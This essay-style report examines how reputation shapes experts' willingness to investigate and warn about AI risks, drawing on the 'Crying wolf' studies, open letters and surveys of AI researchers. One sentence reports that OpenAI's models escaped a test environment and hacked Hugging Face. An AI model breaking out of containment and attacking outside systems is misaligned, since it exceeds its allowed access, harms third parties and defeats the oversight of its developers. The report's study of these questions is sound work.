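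That calculation assumes her guesses are no better than a coin toss. If serious misuse of any particular model is rare, she can say "no" every time and be wrong only one time in ten. Investigating is then worth at most 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.15 points to her, so she guesses. Hidden misuse also helps people who predict that nothing will happen, because the audience sees no news whether the prediction was right or criminals hid the misuse.

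Finally, the reporter asks whether advanced AI will cause human extinction. If the question has no deadline, a researcher who answers "no" can't be proved right during her career, and one who answers "yes" can't be proved wrong. When r is 0.01, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.025 points, a twentieth of the cost in the example.

Adding a deadline creates a different problem. If a researcher says AI won't cause extinction by 2040 and is right, people can give her credit, and if she is wrong, nobody is left to blame her. A colleague who predicts extinction can lose his reputation but can never be rewarded for being right. If they care only about later credit and blame, both do better to say "no" whatever they believe, and neither gains anything by investigating. Researchers do study this question, so they must have reasons other than hoping to be proved right, such as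 concern about the outcome or the respect of colleagues.

### Judging the work before the outcome

Other researchers can judge how someone reached a verdict without knowing whether it is true. Suppose that reviewers find out with probability m whether a commentator investigated, and that her standing is then s points higher if she did. Investigating is worthwhile when

y·r·p_w·(b_I + c_w) + m·s > c_I

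For the extinction question, with r at 0.01 and an investigation cost of 0.5, investigating would be worthwhile if reviewers found out half the time whether an expert had worked carefully, and careful work earned one point. Reviewers wouldn't need to establish who was right. The review would also protect a researcher who did good work but reached a conclusion that later proved wrong.

But reviewers may reward the wrong things, such as a long report with many charts or a method that resembles their own, and researchers will then produce whatever impresses them. Researchers can also apply a good method to the wrong question. Peer judgement is most useful when reviewers ask whether the work could have supported its stated conclusion.

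Replication, in which a second team repeats the work, helps more with some claims than with others. If a researcher reports that a model gave working instructions for an attack in 30 of 100 attempts, another team can run the same requests. That prospect raises r for the test result. It raises r less for the claim that criminals will use the model, which also depends on what criminals want and what other tools they have. Replication can't directly test a claim about extinction. Two teams may also agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same faulty test.

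A commentator could also publish, before she investigates, what each possible result would and wouldn't show. She might write that failing a test would show the model can help an attacker, but passing wouldn't show that it can't. Readers could then compare her verdict with that statement, even if they never learned whether the model was dangerous.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) suggests four questions that a non-specialist can ask about any confident claim: under what conditions it holds, what would change the number, how it is most likely to be wrong, and what the expert deliberately left out. Asking them takes no technical skill, but the listener must be willing to accept "I don't know" as a real answer. If a reporter drops every source who says "I don't know", the remaining quotes will come mostly from people who never say it.

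Such statements would also help audiences identify able experts if, as Backus and Little assume, experts who are better at interpreting evidence are also better at seeing its limits. *REAL ML* (2022), an interview study of machine-learning researchers, lends this assumption a little support. Junior researchers reported much more difficulty than senior ones in recognising the limitations of their own work. Some interviewees attributed this partly to how few peer-reviewed papers discuss limitations, which leaves newcomers to learn about them from advisers over several years.

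Seniority isn't the same as ability, however, and the researchers were describing their own difficulties. Some junior researchers also found it hard to describe limitations without overemphasising them. An audience that treated every list of caveats as a sign of skill would encourage people to add more, including ones that don't affect the conclusion.

### Reviewers with reputations of their own

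An official who can't judge whether a question is answerable has to ask other experts, but Backus and Little accept that these experts may have strong career concerns too. Researchers who have made confident claims about AI risk won't want to say that nobody could have known. Others who have failed to find an answer would be glad to hear that the question was unanswerable. Researchers across a whole field might call their questions answerable to attract funding, or unanswerable to excuse their failures.

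Experts' judgements of certainty may also reflect their politics. In *Are economists overconfident?*, Kozlowski and Van Gunten analysed a survey of 51 economists at seven elite American universities. Those with more ideologically consistent views reported more certainty than their peers, but only on topics closely related to the dispute over free markets and government intervention. The survey didn't cover AI researchers, and a correlation in such a small group doesn't show that ideology caused the certainty. But it gives a reason to doubt that people with firm views on AI would be neutral judges of what the evidence can settle.

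A reviewer often doesn't need to belong to the field in dispute. Suppose a researcher runs 100 test conversations, sees no dangerous behaviour and declares that the model misbehaves in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A statistician who knows nothing about AI can work out that a model which misbehaves once in every 1,000 conversations on average would still pass all 100 tests about 90 per cent of the time, so the tests couldn't have supported the claim. The researcher would need about 3,000 clean conversations to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. The statistician can point this out without taking a position on whether the model is safe, and her reputation doesn't depend on the answer.

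Officials can reduce the remaining bias by asking reviewers, before anyone sees a test's results, what the test could establish, and by choosing reviewers who would welcome different answers. They could also learn enough about research methods to recognise unsupported claims themselves, as Backus and Little suggest for decision makers or whoever evaluates the experts.

This reply works well for a stated test and fairly well for parts of the misuse question. It is much weaker for extinction, because researchers disagree about what would count as evidence. Some think arguments about how advanced AI would behave can support a confident conclusion, while others think only observations of real systems can. A statistician can't settle that disagreement by counting test conversations, and most of the people who know the arguments well enough to judge them have already taken a side.

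## Experiments on warning about unlikely risks

A researcher who correctly warns that a new AI model has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a serious accident will probably look mistaken, because the accident probably won't happen. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. The participants included members of the public in the United States and China, local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers. *Crying wolf* is still a working paper, and Caviola's list of publications gives no journal for it.

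### Why a justified warning usually looks wrong

In the first study's scenario, an expert on biological risks believes there is a 5 per cent chance that a dangerous virus will emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions, but a $10 billion vaccine would prevent all the harm. If the death toll would be 2 million, the vaccine saves 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each, which most people would consider money well spent. But there is a 95 per cent chance that the virus never appears, and critics can then say that the expert wasted $10 billion.

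In general, a precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of the precaution. If the harm is 100 times as large as that cost, any chance above 1 per cent justifies the precaution. An expert who cares only about her reputation needs to be far more confident before she warns. In the numerical example for Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, an expert with a reputation of 50 per cent warns only when she thinks the harm is at least 60 per cent likely. Between 1 and 60 per cent, she does better to keep quiet even though the public would want the warning.

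Such an expert fears *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Insuring a house against fire is an equally good decision whether or not the house burns down, but it looks wise only if there is a fire.

An audience should learn only a little from a disaster that doesn't happen. Suppose people think a warner is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist. If she is careful, the risk really is 5 per cent, and if she is an alarmist, her warnings mean nothing. When the disaster doesn't happen, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she is careful from 50 to 49 per cent. An audience that dismisses her after one year without a disaster is therefore greatly overreacting.

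### Signing a warning or sending it anonymously

In the first study, Caviola and colleagues asked 397 Americans to imagine being the expert on biological risks. They told half that the public would know who gave the warning, and the other half that their identity would stay secret. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 on average and the second at 5.25. The groups differed more in their fear of blame, which averaged 4.12 in the first group and 2.90 in the second.

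Even the group whose names would be public leaned slightly towards warning, since 4 is the middle of the scale, whereas the expert in the reputation model would have said nothing at 5 per cent. People presumably care about the victims as well as their own standing, although it is easier to say one would warn than to do it.

Later studies compared two kinds of risk with about the same expected harm. In one study, 539 Americans imagined a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million. In the scenario, they planned to warn about it publicly but could instead pay a quarter of their monthly income to warn anonymously. In another study, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue, which was either a 1 per cent chance of losing $100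 million or a 99 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The table gives average ratings, which can be compared only within a row.

| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, very severe risk | Likely, less severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| 539 Americans | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 local policymakers | Anonymous or signed article | 3.87 | 4.14 |
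| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

Caviola and colleagues report that policymakers favoured anonymity more when warning about the unlikely loss, yet the average for that warning is lower. This makes sense if the five-point scale ran from anonymous at the bottom to signed at the top. Both averages are well above the midpoint, so on that reading the policymakers generally preferred to sign both warnings, though their preference was somewhat weaker for the unlikely loss.

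Caviola and colleagues repeated the storm study in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants, who were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity whether the storm was likely or not. They suggest this may be because people in a more collectivist society care more about what others think.

These comparisons have a weakness that is hard to avoid. To keep the expected harm equal, Caviola and colleagues had to make the unlikely risk much more severe than the likely one. Participants may therefore have feared ridicule not only because the storm was unlikely, but also because 100 million deaths sounds outlandish.

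### What AI researchers fear

The 500 AI researchers in the table had all published at leading machine-learning conferences. They imagined warning society and the government over the next five years about risks from advanced AI, such as job losses, the suffering of AI systems and catastrophic events. One risk was unlikely but severe and the other was likely but moderate, and both were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning about the unlikely, severe risk.

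Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, observes that scientists who warn of new catastrophic risks may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views, because evidence about such risks is scarce and some speculation is unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives an example from AI. The journal *Nature* dismissed concerns about existential risk as "fearmongering narratives", although some of the field's leading scientists had raised them, including Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley.

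The study of AI researchers measured what they feared in an imagined situation. It doesn't show how many have kept quiet about a risk they believed in, since a person can worry about criticism and still speak up.

All the participants who imagined giving a warning read that the virus had a 5 per cent chance of emerging, whereas a real expert might need three weeks or three years to estimate that. In the terms of the commentator model, investigating took them no effort. The experiments therefore show how fear of blame affects whether people pass on what they already believe, but they don't measure whether it discourages people from finding out. It could well do so, because someone who expects to keep an alarming result to herself has less reason to run a test that might produce one.

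### Evidence, hindsight and stated odds

Caviola and colleagues found that participants were right to expect outcome bias. People judged a decision to warn less justifiable when the risk did not materialise than when it did. Judges and lawyers did the same, even though their work requires them to decide whether someone acted reasonably at the time.

People were more willing to warn when there was objective evidence for the risk. Nobody blames an astronomer for pointing out a visible asteroid, even if it misses. Most serious risks from AI are harder to see. A commentator who says that a future model may deceive its developers relies on arguments and on tests that others may interpret differently, so people who doubt the conclusion can blame her judgement. Investigating can protect her as well as inform her, because she can point to a published test that others can repeat if what she warned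 about never happens.

A warner can also protect herself by saying how likely she thought the risk was. When a risk had not materialised, participants considered her more trustworthy and less blameworthy if she had done this. The earlier Bayes' rule example shows why this is reasonable. If she says that an accident "will happen", and people take that to mean a 90 per cent chance, a year without one should lower her reputation from 50 to 9 per cent, but only to 49 per cent if she says the chance is 5 per cent.

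Research on weather warnings provides similar evidence. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people are more likely to trust and follow warnings about snowstorms and icy roads when the warnings include a probability.

But a low probability may also make people less likely to believe a warning. In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) asked 389 policymakers to rate two statements about global temperatures over the next 75 years. One gave a 5 per cent chance of a rise of at least 6.3ºF, and the other a 95 per cent chance of a rise of at least 3.8ºF. Both could come from the same forecast, and for half the participants the researchers reversed the statements so that the low probability went with the smaller rise. The policymakers still found the low-probability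 statement less credible, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was about the same size among 308 judges and lawyers, and about twice as large among 201 doctors who read a medical consultant's estimates.

The weather research compared warnings with and without a probability, whereas Neto and colleagues compared low probabilities with high ones, so their findings don't contradict each other. An honest warner who says "5 per cent" protects her reputation if nothing happens, but she may also reduce the chance that anyone acts. A commentator who mainly wants action therefore has a reason to leave the number out.

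### Speaking first

Caviola and colleagues found that people are much more likely to warn about an unlikely, large-scale risk if others have already done so, because they would then share the blame for a false alarm. In the researchers' simulation, a few experts who thought the risk was high could set off a cascade of warnings from others.

Suppose five researchers have all seen the same worrying evidence. One will warn whatever the others do, the second will warn if one person already has, the third if two have, and so on. All five warn, but if the first researcher is away, nobody does. The public can hear either five warnings or none on the same evidence, so the number of warnings is a poor guide to its strength. The people who speak first also tend to be those with the highest estimates of the risk, so an audience that hears only them will overestimate how high experts in general think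 the risk is.

People who warn later may do so for safety in numbers, but they may also treat the first warning as evidence or simply copy others. A cascade can therefore spread a mistaken warning as easily as a correct one.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and said he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Caviola has credited experts like him with making it easier for others to warn about AI. Hinton gave up a position at a leading AI company, but he had less to fear than most because he had a long record and few working years left, which fits Holmstrom's model. A doctoral student with the same worries would have risked far more. Some people who left AI companies had also signed contracts that discouraged them from criticising their former employers.

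Later that month, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The timing is weak evidence that Hinton began a cascade, because an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems had appeared in March, before he left Google, and the rapid progress of chatbots was alarming many people at once.

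Joint statements, unlike cascades, also don't require anyone to go first in public, because the organisers can collect names privately and publish them all on the same day. Signers of the 2023 statement ran little risk of being proved wrong, because it gave no date, probability or specific forecast. Signing may even have been good publicity for company leaders. Critics suspected that they benefited from describing their own products as powerful enough to be dangerous.

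### A letter with more than a thousand names

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the signatories. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, Shengjia Zhao, also signed.

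The risk of signing probably depended on the employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the idea of being able to pace AI development, and an Anthropic employee had little reason to expect punishment for signing a letter that the company's chief executive had also signed. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment, and Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Neither article reports that anyone suffered for signing, but both appeared within about a day of the letter, which was too soon to know.

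The letter also came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Objective evidence like this makes people more willing to warn. An employee who signed in July 2026 could cite an event that OpenAI had confirmed, whereas Hinton in 2023 had to rely mainly on arguments about future systems.

The letter's wording also made it easier to sign, because people didn't have to endorse a particular view of the risks or think it was time to act. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised the letter for asking for preparations without demanding an immediate slowdown, and for leaving out the full scope of the threat. But signatories can't control how others describe their position. Gold's article opens by saying that they urged the government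 to slow AI development, which goes further than the letter does.

It is less clear how much signing affected a person's reputation. A few prominent signatories had their comments published beside the letter, but most were names in a very long list. Each gets only a small share of the credit if the warning proves right, or of the blame if it proves wrong. Sharing the blame makes people more willing to speak, but it gives them less reason to check what they are saying. In the earlier example with a reward of 4 and a penalty of 1, investigating is worth up to 2.5 points, but if a joint letter cuts both the reward and the penalty to a tenth, it is worth only up to 0.25.

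The total of 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* counts each person once, but the comments show that people can sign for very different reasons. Dawn Song cites her team's evaluations, which found that AI agents can discover and exploit weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan writes that the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised her in a decade of working in AI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, says he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too.

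A signature therefore shows that someone was concerned enough to attach her name. Many signatories may have been well informed, since people who work with unreleased models every day can learn things that would take an outsider months to discover. But readers can't tell from the list who had examined the evidence and who trusted colleagues. Organisers of a future letter could ask each signatory to state whether she had tested the claim herself, read others' tests or relied on general experience.

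### Whether false alarms use up credibility

People who worry about AI disagree about how often to warn. Some argue that experts should save their warnings for the clearest dangers, because credibility is limited and audiences punish false alarms. Others say audiences should judge a warning by the probability the expert gave. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* takes the second view. It urges readers not to dismiss someone who warned of an unlikely catastrophe because it did not happen, but to ask what probability she gave and whether it was high enough to justify precautions.

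Bayes' rule partly supports both sides. One false alarm about a 5 per cent risk should lower a warner's reputation from 50 to 49 per cent, but ten in a row should lower it to 37 per cent and twenty to 26 per cent. Even an audience that scores warnings perfectly will therefore trust her less if none of the risks occur. This seems harsh, because a careful warner who assigns a 5 per cent probability to each of twenty independent risks has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them occur.

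Scoring people by the probabilities they state also works slowly for rare events. If someone warns of separate 5 per cent risks, 59 in a row must fail to happen before a critic can say that a truthful warner would have such a record less than one time in twenty. For 1 per cent risks, the number is 299. An alarmist who always says "1 per cent" can therefore go a whole career without anyone being able to show that her numbers are wrong. Warnings about successive AI models are also rarely independent, since the same mistaken assumption may lie behind all of them.

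One person's false alarm can damage other people's credibility too. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of the harms of forecasting, a forecaster complained that people dismiss reliable forecasts after some inaccurate ones: "All forecasts get tarred with the same brush." A commentator who issues a careless warning keeps any attention it brings, while her colleagues share the loss of trust. Another forecaster pointed out that people may accuse someone who correctly predicted an event of having caused it, so even a correct warning may be risky for the person who gives it.

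False alarms can do harm beyond the loss of trust. Nautilus' article *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, on the human costs of faulty disaster warnings, describes a woman in Carnation, Washington, who heard the town's dam siren in July 2020 and prepared for a wall of water.

On the other side, *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe can do so much harm that people need an exceptionally strong case to set one aside. The published version adds that good advisers will often tell people things they don't want to hear, so disrespect for an unwelcome messenger is a danger sign, especially when the critics have interests of their own at stake. This is a persuasive reason to examine a warning from a scientist like Russell. It is less helpful to an official with fifty warnings, because she still has to decide which to examine first, and she can follow the advice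 to listen to experts only as far as she can tell who they are.

Some of the dispute has more to do with who bears the harm than with credibility. Suppose that delaying an AI model costs its developer $1 million, and that an accident would do $100 million of damage, of which the developer would pay $10 million. The public would want a delay whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 1 per cent, but the developer gains from one only above 10 per cent. If a researcher honestly reports a 5 per cent risk with every new model, her warnings are useful to the public, but the developer has a financial reason to ignore them. After enough of them, its managers may stop reading her reports and miss one in which she estimates a 30 per cent risk. Making the developer pay for more of the damage would solve this problem, which better scoring would not.

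### Anonymous warnings and routine questions

Caviola and colleagues propose anonymous warning systems for experts. An institution would publish the experts' estimates, arguments and evidence without their names, along with their expertise and perhaps the type of organisation they work for. The first study gives this idea some support because people said they were more willing to warn when nobody would know who they were. But the researchers told both groups that key decision-makers would take their warnings seriously. In practice, an official may pay less attention to an anonymous warning than to one from a named professor, and the experiment doesn't show whether the extra warnings would make up for that.

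Hiding a name may also be difficult, because the details that make a warning credible are often the ones that would identify its author. If only four people outside a company have tested its model, an anonymous report of the results narrows the possible authors to four.

For the decision to investigate, anonymity has a more basic drawback. It removes the penalty for being wrong, but it removes the reward for being right as well. In the commentator model, b_I and c_w both become zero, so an expert who cares only about her reputation will not investigate if it takes any effort at all. She would have no reason to submit a warning either. The people who remain are those who care about the outcome. If such a person values correct advice v points more than wrong advice, she investigates when

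y·p_w·v > c_I

With a full audience, guesses no better than a coin toss and an investigation cost of 0.5, v must exceed 1. Anonymous systems therefore best suit people who already have the information, such as an employee who has seen a worrying test result. They are much less likely to motivate an outsider to spend three weeks looking for such a result.

Letting experts reveal their names later would restore the reward, but only those who turned out to be right would do so. Someone who anonymously warned of twenty independent risks, each with a 5 per cent chance, would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success to claim, and nobody would learn about the failures, so the system would soon fill up with guesses. It might be better for a trusted institution to know who gave each warning, privately record how well it was supported, and use that record when awarding grants or appointments.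 Experts could then still benefit from careful work without risking public ridicule. The institution would have to judge each warning by the evidence available at the time, or it would reproduce the outcome bias in private.

Caviola and colleagues also suggest that institutions regularly ask experts to list the risks they see, including unlikely and speculative ones, assess each risk, and recommend how to deal with it. An expert who reports a 5 per cent risk when asked should attract less blame than one who calls a journalist. None of the ten studies appears to have tested this proposal directly.

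Asking all the experts the same question at the same time has advantages that anonymity lacks. Nobody has to go first, and officials also hear from experts who think the risk is small and would never have signed a letter about it. The institution can record the probability each expert gives, so later readers can see that someone who warned of a disaster gave it a 5 per cent chance and did not predict it. Experts also have less reason to stay silent, since anyone who left out a danger she had good reason to know about would have to explain the omission.

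But people who have to fill in a form can guess, and a routine question that protects them from blame gives them little reason to do more. Asking often would make this worse, because experts who get a form every month have no time for three weeks of tests. Institutions could reduce the problem by asking less often, paying experts for the time they spend answering, and requiring them to state what they checked. Institutions could also accept "I haven't looked into this" as an answer, which would at least show where nobody had investigated.

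## How far AI researchers have studied the safety arguments they judge

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Only about one in ten called the subject a particular interest. Nearly all respondents still gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

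Most researchers never speak about AI risk in public, so surveys like this are only indirect evidence about commentators. Unlike testing a model, investigating extinction risk consists mostly of reading arguments and looking for their weak points. Anyone can do that without a company's permission, so lack of access can't explain why so few researchers have done it.

### What 111 experts knew and believed

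In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine-learning experience to find out whether experts who dismiss AI risk know the case for it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 10 per cent replied, giving a sample of 111. Most of the people contacted had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Two-thirds of those who replied were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

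Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows, for each concept, the share of respondents who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
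| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek things like self-preservation whatever their goals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
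| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% |

In Field's survey, 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. The abstract wrongly describes this as the share who had heard of it.

These ratings are a better measure of whether respondents know a term than of whether they have thought about the idea behind it. Most people who train AI models practise some form of empirical risk minimization, yet 43 per cent of the sample barely knew the term. Just over half (51 per cent) agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63 per cent were unfamiliar with the name for that idea.

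Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to try to preserve itself.

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were only slightly less likely to see AI as a tool. The strongest correlation that Field reports between familiarity and belief was between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that we can always turn AI off. It was −0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that differences in familiarity account for about 9 per cent of the variation in that belief. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known of the four safety concepts, had almost no correlation with any of the main beliefs.

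Some of Field's comparisons show larger gaps. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But fewer than 30 people knew it that well, so the 15 per cent is only three or four people.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes dismissal

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. It is at least as plausible that scepticism causes the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who thinks the idea of AI taking control is absurd has little reason to read about it. People who can explain the twelve astrological houses probably believe in astrology more than people who can't, but nobody concludes that ignorance causes doubt about astrology. A correlation between knowing the safety arguments and believing them therefore can't show that the arguments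 are good, though this doesn't mean they are bad.

Field's data could also support the opposite case. People who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to agree that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about (correlation 0.28). By Field's reasoning, worry about AI might come from unfamiliarity with machine learning. Many researchers believe something similar. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

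Including safety researchers in Field's sample also produces a correlation even if familiarity makes no difference among the other respondents, because safety researchers know the terms from their work and are far more worried than everyone else. Their average ratings all match fractions of seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, but even a group that small can affect the correlation. They agree less than others that people overstate catastrophic risks, by about 1.7 points. If one respondent in twelve is a safety researcher, and safety researchers rate their familiarity with instrumental convergence 2 points higher than others do, these differences alone would give a correlation of about −0.17 with a typical spread of answers. Field found −0.23.

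The people who didn't reply may matter more. Suppose 400 researchers know the arguments well and half of them are worried. If 10 per cent of the worried researchers and 5 per cent of the unworried ones answer a survey about AI safety, it reaches 20 worried researchers and 10 unworried ones, so two-thirds of the well-informed respondents are worried rather than half. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The consent form told participants that the survey would assess their familiarity with AI safety concepts.

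Field also ran a small experiment that could have shown whether reading safety arguments makes people more concerned. Each participant rated the same nine statements before and after reading one randomly chosen passage. Three of the passages, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about advanced technology. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance.

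This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached it, about 22 per passage. An expert who has dismissed an idea for ten years is unlikely to change her mind over a few paragraphs, even if three weeks of study would persuade her.

### How much thought lies behind the survey answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it asked respondents how much they had thought about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2023, 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, slightly fewer than said the same about its social impacts.

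AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists "very little" as the lowest option for the question about social impacts, with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." The next option was "a little", for people who had discussed it a few times. Respondents who chose either option gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

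AI Impacts uses this result to answer critics who suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Someone who has barely thought about AI risk probably didn't join a survey because of it, so the median doesn't depend on worried researchers. The invitation also described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. This is a good reply to the critics, but it also means that researchers can give an estimate of 5 per cent without having considered the subject. The median is evidence of what researchers are willing to believe, and much weaker evidence that they investigated and found a risk of that size.

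Researchers who had thought more about the subject tended to estimate higher risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the paper by Grace and colleagues, reports that 34 per cent of those who had thought little gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot. These figures are hard to reconcile with the published paper, in which 38 per cent of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. For both to be right, only about 3 per cent of those who had thought a moderate amount could have done so. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, because the published paper confirms it. The preprint calls the result unclear, since people who worry more may think more.

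In September 2026, AI Impacts published a further survey, described in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024 and about 10 per cent replied. Respondents' median estimate for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the average was 18.3 per cent.

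Researchers might have studied the arguments in the meantime, but the rise doesn't show that they did, because they had also seen another year of rapid progress and worrying had become more respectable. The survey's answers were more than 18 months old by the time it came out.

Researchers appear better informed in surveys that define safety more broadly. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers reported moderate familiarity with AI safety on average, and 68 per cent wanted the field to give it higher priority. But the definition covered any work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy or better at following its operator's intentions. A researcher who makes image recognition more reliable could truthfully report being very familiar with AI safety without having read any argument about extinction.

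In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Field reports that machine-learning researchers preferred material that was technical, written by people in their own field and not very philosophical. Some researchers may therefore never read the arguments because of who usually makes them. Field collected the objections for the survey from 42 of these interviews.

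### When worrying about AI seemed unserious

In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger writes that before 2012 he assumed his colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he concluded in 2023 that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, so researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, though in Krueger's experience they often didn't know the arguments.

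In a 2022 online discussion about why conversations on advanced AI spread so slowly, someone who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory said that raising the topic was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, and rude because it implied that their own work was harmful. It also marked the speaker as part of an odd subculture. Another participant thought that researchers who changed their minds seldom told their peers, for fear of sounding weird. If so, researchers would see few colleagues taking the risk seriously and conclude that there was little to read about.

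This testimony comes from people who already cared about AI risk, on a website where most others did too. It doesn't establish how many researchers kept quiet or how many careers suffered. One person in the same discussion offered the simpler explanation that the arguments weren't very strong and mostly persuaded the sort of people who sought them out.

Still, independent evidence supports the claim that AI safety had a poor reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Krueger as saying that until recently most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, compares the old attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The web page for the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives the difficulty of voicing such concerns as a reason for the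 statement.

In terms of the commentator model, stigma reduces the reward for being right about extinction and adds a penalty for raising the subject, which applies before anyone knows who is right. A young researcher who expects both has no professional reason to read the arguments. She may guess that the topic is silly and say so, and in 2015 her colleagues probably would not have held it against her.

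Saphra says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Some applicants may care more about a career in a booming industry than about safety, but unlike earlier students, they have a reason to learn the standard arguments.

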